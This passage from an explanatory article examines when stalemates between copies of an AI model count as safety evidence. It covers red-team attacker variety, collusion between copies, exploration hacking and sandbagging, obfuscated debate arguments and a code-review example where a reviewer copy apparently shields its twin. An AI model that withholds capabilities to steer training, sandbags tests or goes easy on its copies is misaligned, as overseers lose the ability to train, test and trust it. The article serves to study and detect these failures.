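| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender also learns, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Training the defender too delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. If Tava had stopped after 12 rounds, training both sides would have seemed to solve the problem.

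The likely cause is the reward, which depended only on whether an attack succeeded. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and training made attacks like them more common. By the end of the first training run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. The attack success rate did not reflect this loss of variety. After 24 rounds, every attacker, including those that had lost almost half their variety, could break the original defender on every test task within eight tries.

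Tava ran each version only once, and chance made a large difference early on. After two rounds with identical settings, the first two versions scored 0.915 and 1.074. Attacks had also become longer, which accounts for part of the measured decline. The defender received only brief updates, and by the end about 60% of the training attacks still succeeded. A defender that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing.

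Liu and colleagues found that self-play attacks stay more varied than attacks on a fixed defender. Tava's results are compatible with this, since they show the same difference after 12 rounds. It is unknown whether Self-RedTeam's attacks would also become less varied with longer training. Its attacker gets an extra reward for preserving the intent of each seed, which may help keep the attacks varied. Tava suggests rewarding attacks for being different from one another, but hasn't tested whether this would preserve variety without making the attacks less successful.

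## When is a stalemate between copies evidence of safety?

Suppose two copies of a model play, debate or attack each other thousands of times, and neither finds a way to win. A developer might conclude that the model has no serious weakness. This argument is better than one based on an even average score, because if each copy wins half the games in a contest without luck, each has weaknesses that the other can exploit. If almost every game ends in a draw, or every attack fails, the copies have at least found no such weaknesses.

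But the argument works only if four things are true:

1. The opponent was trying to win.
2. It was able to find the weakness.
3. The scoring would have registered a success.
4. Real opponents are no different from the copy.

### What each premise requires

An opponent that training has rewarded only for winning probably tries to win. But copies can cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents. If an attacker goes easy on its copy, the resulting stalemate looks the same as one produced by a strong defence.

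The second premise is more plausible when the opponent has more time, skill or information than any real attacker would. It fails if both copies share a blind spot, as KataGo's did. In a debate, it can fail even when both copies know that something is wrong. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw. They hope this strategy will lose in a newer form of debate, in which one side breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

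Developers can check the scoring by testing it on examples whose correct result they already know. A classifier that overlooks some kind of harmful answer will record successful attacks as failures. A score that counts only harmful answers can't distinguish a good defender from one that refuses everything.

The last premise is true if the developer controls every agent the model will meet. It fails when outsiders use methods the copy never tried, such as attacks spread over a conversation instead of contained in a single prompt.

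One false premise is enough to undermine the argument, and the score alone doesn't reveal which one it is.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it, so a model could influence its own training by avoiding certain actions. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this behaviour as almost never taking the actions that the developer wants to reinforce, despite being capable of taking them. The model could show that capability by taking those actions when someone rewords the prompt or slightly changes its weights.

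The second condition distinguishes exploration hacking from a blind spot. KataGo's copies didn't attack each other's rings because they had never learned how, so they weren't withholding a skill they had.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, shows why avoidance works. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

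If all the answers earn the same reward, none has an advantage, and the rewards teach the model nothing. Suppose only one kind of answer earns a reward and the model answers each prompt eight times. If it gives the rewarded answer 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight earns the reward is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%.

If the model gives that answer 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 0.8%. Training will then look as if it has reached the limit of the model's ability.

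The definition of exploration hacking covers training. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly in a test, and a model can use exploration hacking to sandbag a test that includes reinforcement learning. Either behaviour can produce a stalemate between copies. If both copies know a winning argument and avoid it, neither loses to it, and you can't tell from their win rate that the argument exists.

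Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to avoid successful actions on selected tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the ability, although the models still did well on related tasks. This shows that a model can resist training in this way, but not that models do so without being taught. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training. The models did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when they got it directly from the instructions.

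The deliberately altered models were fairly easy to catch, whether by monitoring their written reasoning, monitoring their actions alone, or adding random noise to their weights. Fine-tuning them on examples of good work quickly restored the missing ability. These results are encouraging for simple strategies, but a model that hid its intentions better might escape the same checks.

### Why a safety case for debate depends on it

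A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate, with the agent playing both sides. The safety case makes four claims:

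1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't take enough harmful actions to cause an unacceptable outcome.

A developer who sees that training has stopped improving either debater has evidence of a *local* equilibrium, in which neither side gains from the small changes that training tries. Whether it is also close to a global equilibrium depends on strategies the debaters haven't tried. If one copy knows a strong objection to a false answer but never raises it, training can level off while the false answer keeps winning. The first claim is then false, and the second claim's limit on errors no longer applies.

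The safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an *exploration guarantee*. They don't know how to obtain one and call this "a major gap" in the sketch. The idea is attractive partly because it depends only on whether a better strategy was available, so nobody has to define or detect bad intentions.

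Ruling out exploration hacking might not be enough, though. Buhl and colleagues think it is the main obstacle, but they call this mostly a hunch. Training can also get stuck by accident, and they have no good evidence that it won't.

### When the argument does work

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a stalemate between copies is reassuring if the policy is close to equilibrium, so that its exploitability is low. If a best-responding opponent would win no more than 52% of games on average, then no opponent would win more than that, including opponents nobody has built yet. This guarantee comes from the limit on exploitability, which requires a proof or an exact calculation, and the even score between copies does not strengthen it.

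A developer with a finite list of policies can check a weaker version of this condition, which Sanjaya and colleagues used in their study of chess. Let M be the payoff matrix, and let p list how often a player uses each policy. If every entry of

Mp

is zero or less, no policy on the list beats this mixture on average. An opponent that isn't on the list still might.

Without a calculation, the players' strength offers some guidance. Cycles are rarer among highly rated chess players than among average ones, so a draw between two very strong chess programs is better evidence of safety than a draw between two mediocre ones. Draws between programs with different designs are better still, because the programs are less likely to share a blind spot. KataGo's defeats show that even superhuman programs can be beaten, so such draws make safety more likely but don't prove it.

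The fourth premise also holds when a system consists only of copies. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of that model, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent in such a team works only with copies of itself, so tests with copies would be more relevant than tests with other models. A computer can also check a formal proof, so much of the scoring can be automated.

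The test still has to resemble the real system. A trial with two copies may not reveal what happens among 1,000. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents could combine into serious failures. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that separate instances could coordinate without communicating, because they run on the same model. If the copies read web pages or emails, outsiders can also influence them.

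### Using symmetry to measure overconfidence

Some experiments use the symmetry between copies to check a model's confidence without needing to know the right answer. If exactly one of two debaters will win, their correct probabilities of winning must add up to 100%. A model that debates its own copy and takes both sides equally often must win exactly half the time, so its average estimate of its chance of winning should be 50%, whoever deserves to win each debate.

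Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to test ten language models on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds. After writing each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning, with the estimate presented as a bet. The table gives the averages for 60 debates of each type:

| Debate | After the opening speech | After the final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
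|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies, told that their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

In the second row, the two final estimates add up to about 150%, so the models overestimated their chances by an average of 25 percentage points. They also became more confident as they read more of the other side's arguments. When the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, the models started at that figure on average but still became more confident.

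Debates between copies can also show how individual models differ. Average opening estimates of their chance of winning ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In debates between different models, a high estimate could be justified if the model was better than its opponents. Each average comes from only 12 estimates, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

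Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides' confidence to be above 75%. That is slightly too strong, because each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both have good reason to feel confident. But such cases would have to balance out over many debates, and the averages of 75% and 83% show that they didn't.

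The method was particularly useful here because the verdicts were unreliable. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time. Neither problem affects the calculation, since the two sides' win rates still add up to 100%. But the calculation doesn't show which side was overconfident in a given debate or whether either side's arguments were true.

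### Unbalanced starting positions

Chess programmers have long had to deal with draws between strong programs. According to the Stockfish project, the draw rate between top programs of similar strength approaches 100% when they start from balanced positions. A match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, but the draws make the difference in Elo ratings look small.

One solution is to start from positions that favour one side. Pohl, in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, collected the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players, then used a chess program to select positions where White had a clear advantage but not necessarily a winning one. Pohl also reports 1,000-game matches between Stockfish 16 and another program, Torch 1, with different sets of openings:

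| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | +15 |
| Unbalanced, from an earlier set | 375 | 470 | 155 | +78 |

The unbalanced positions in the second match gave each program more opportunities to win or lose, which made the difference between them easier to see, so the larger Elo difference doesn't mean that Stockfish played better in that match. If we treat the games as independent, Stockfish's lead is about 4.9 times the standard error in the first match and 10 times in the second. A match with unbalanced openings would therefore need only about a quarter as many games to detect the difference equally reliably.

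Too much imbalance hides the difference again, because each program wins whenever it has White. Pohl recommends keeping draws between about 45% and 60%. In one set of matches, a larger advantage for White cut draws from 53.7% to 32.9%, and the Elo difference fell from 82 to 67, although chance may account for some of that fall. TCEC, a championship for chess programs, aims to keep draws below 80% in some of its leagues while limiting the number of game pairs in which the same colour wins both games.

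Stockfish's developers adopted an earlier set of these openings for testing changes to the program. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected draws to fall from about 90% to about 50%. According to the announcement, the new openings would slightly favour changes that help in sharp positions, so the test measures something a little different from ordinary chess.

Unbalanced openings can help show which of two slightly different versions of a program is stronger, but two exact copies that swap sides will still tie on average. To learn something from exact copies, a tester has to know what result correct play would produce from the starting position. If White should win, every draw or loss for White means White made a mistake.

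### Other ways to break a stalemate

The forum user Modern Times ran a tournament with unbalanced openings (*COMPLETED*), in which White won 303 of 728 games and Black won one. A program that always had White would have looked far stronger than it was. To avoid this, Stockfish's testing system scores games in pairs, with the programs swapping colours between games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* distinguishes five results for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and explains that this takes far fewer games than scoring each one separately. It also lets the developers estimate how biased the openings are. Swapping sides would also help in debates like Prasad and Nguyen's, where one side won 70% of the time.

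**Unequal computing budgets.** A tester can give one copy more time to think, or let it make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a winning attack, 100 independent attempts have a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the copy never tries the right kind of attack, the chance remains zero. Buhl and colleagues suggest another version of this test, in which one debater trains further while the other stays frozen. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't overlooking or avoiding much. But the debater that trains further could also be holding back, so the researchers also suggest estimating the possible gains with a separate, trusted model.

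Developers can plant a known flaw in a system and check whether the test finds it, as Jang and colleagues did with their altered models. If the test misses the planted flaw, its failure to find others is little evidence that the system is safe. A test that finds the planted flaw could still miss natural ones, which may be subtler or of a different kind.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a model to write software and a copy of the model to review each program. The reviewer succeeds if it finds an input that makes the program fail seriously. It succeeds on only four of 200 programs, and the company wants to know whether the other 196 are safe to release to the public.

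The engineers first test the scoring system. They plant a serious fault in each of 40 other programs and record an input that triggers it. When they run these inputs, the system registers all 40 failures, so it works for faults of this kind.

They then ask the reviewer to find the planted faults without the inputs, and it finds 12, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding natural faults, the four it found suggest that about

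4 / 0.30 ≈ 13

of the 200 programs are faulty. The original result is therefore poor evidence that the software is safe.

Next, the reviewer gets 16 attempts at each program. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of finding the fault, the reviewer would find nearly all of the faults, but it finds 14. It keeps missing the same ones, so more computing time evidently won't solve the problem.

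To find out whether the reviewer lacks the ability or isn't using it, the engineers remove the sentence in its instructions that says a copy of the same model wrote the program. With a single attempt per program, the reviewer now finds 33 of the 40 faults. It could find most of them all along, so the first premise was false. The engineers still don't know whether it was deliberately protecting its copy or just assumed the copy's work was sound.

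With the new instructions, the reviewer finds faults in 15 of the original 200 programs. At a success rate of 33 in 40, that suggests a total of about 18 faulty programs, with three still undiscovered. The public won't attack the software the way a copy does, so the company also asks two outside engineers and another developer's model to examine the remaining 185 programs. They find seven more faulty ones, five of which mishandle time zones. None of the planted faults involved time zones, which is why the estimate of three was too low.

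The company now knows that at least 22 of the 200 programs are faulty, or 11% instead of 2%. It repairs them, plants a new set of faults that includes time-zone errors, and tests the reviewer again before relying on it for the next release.
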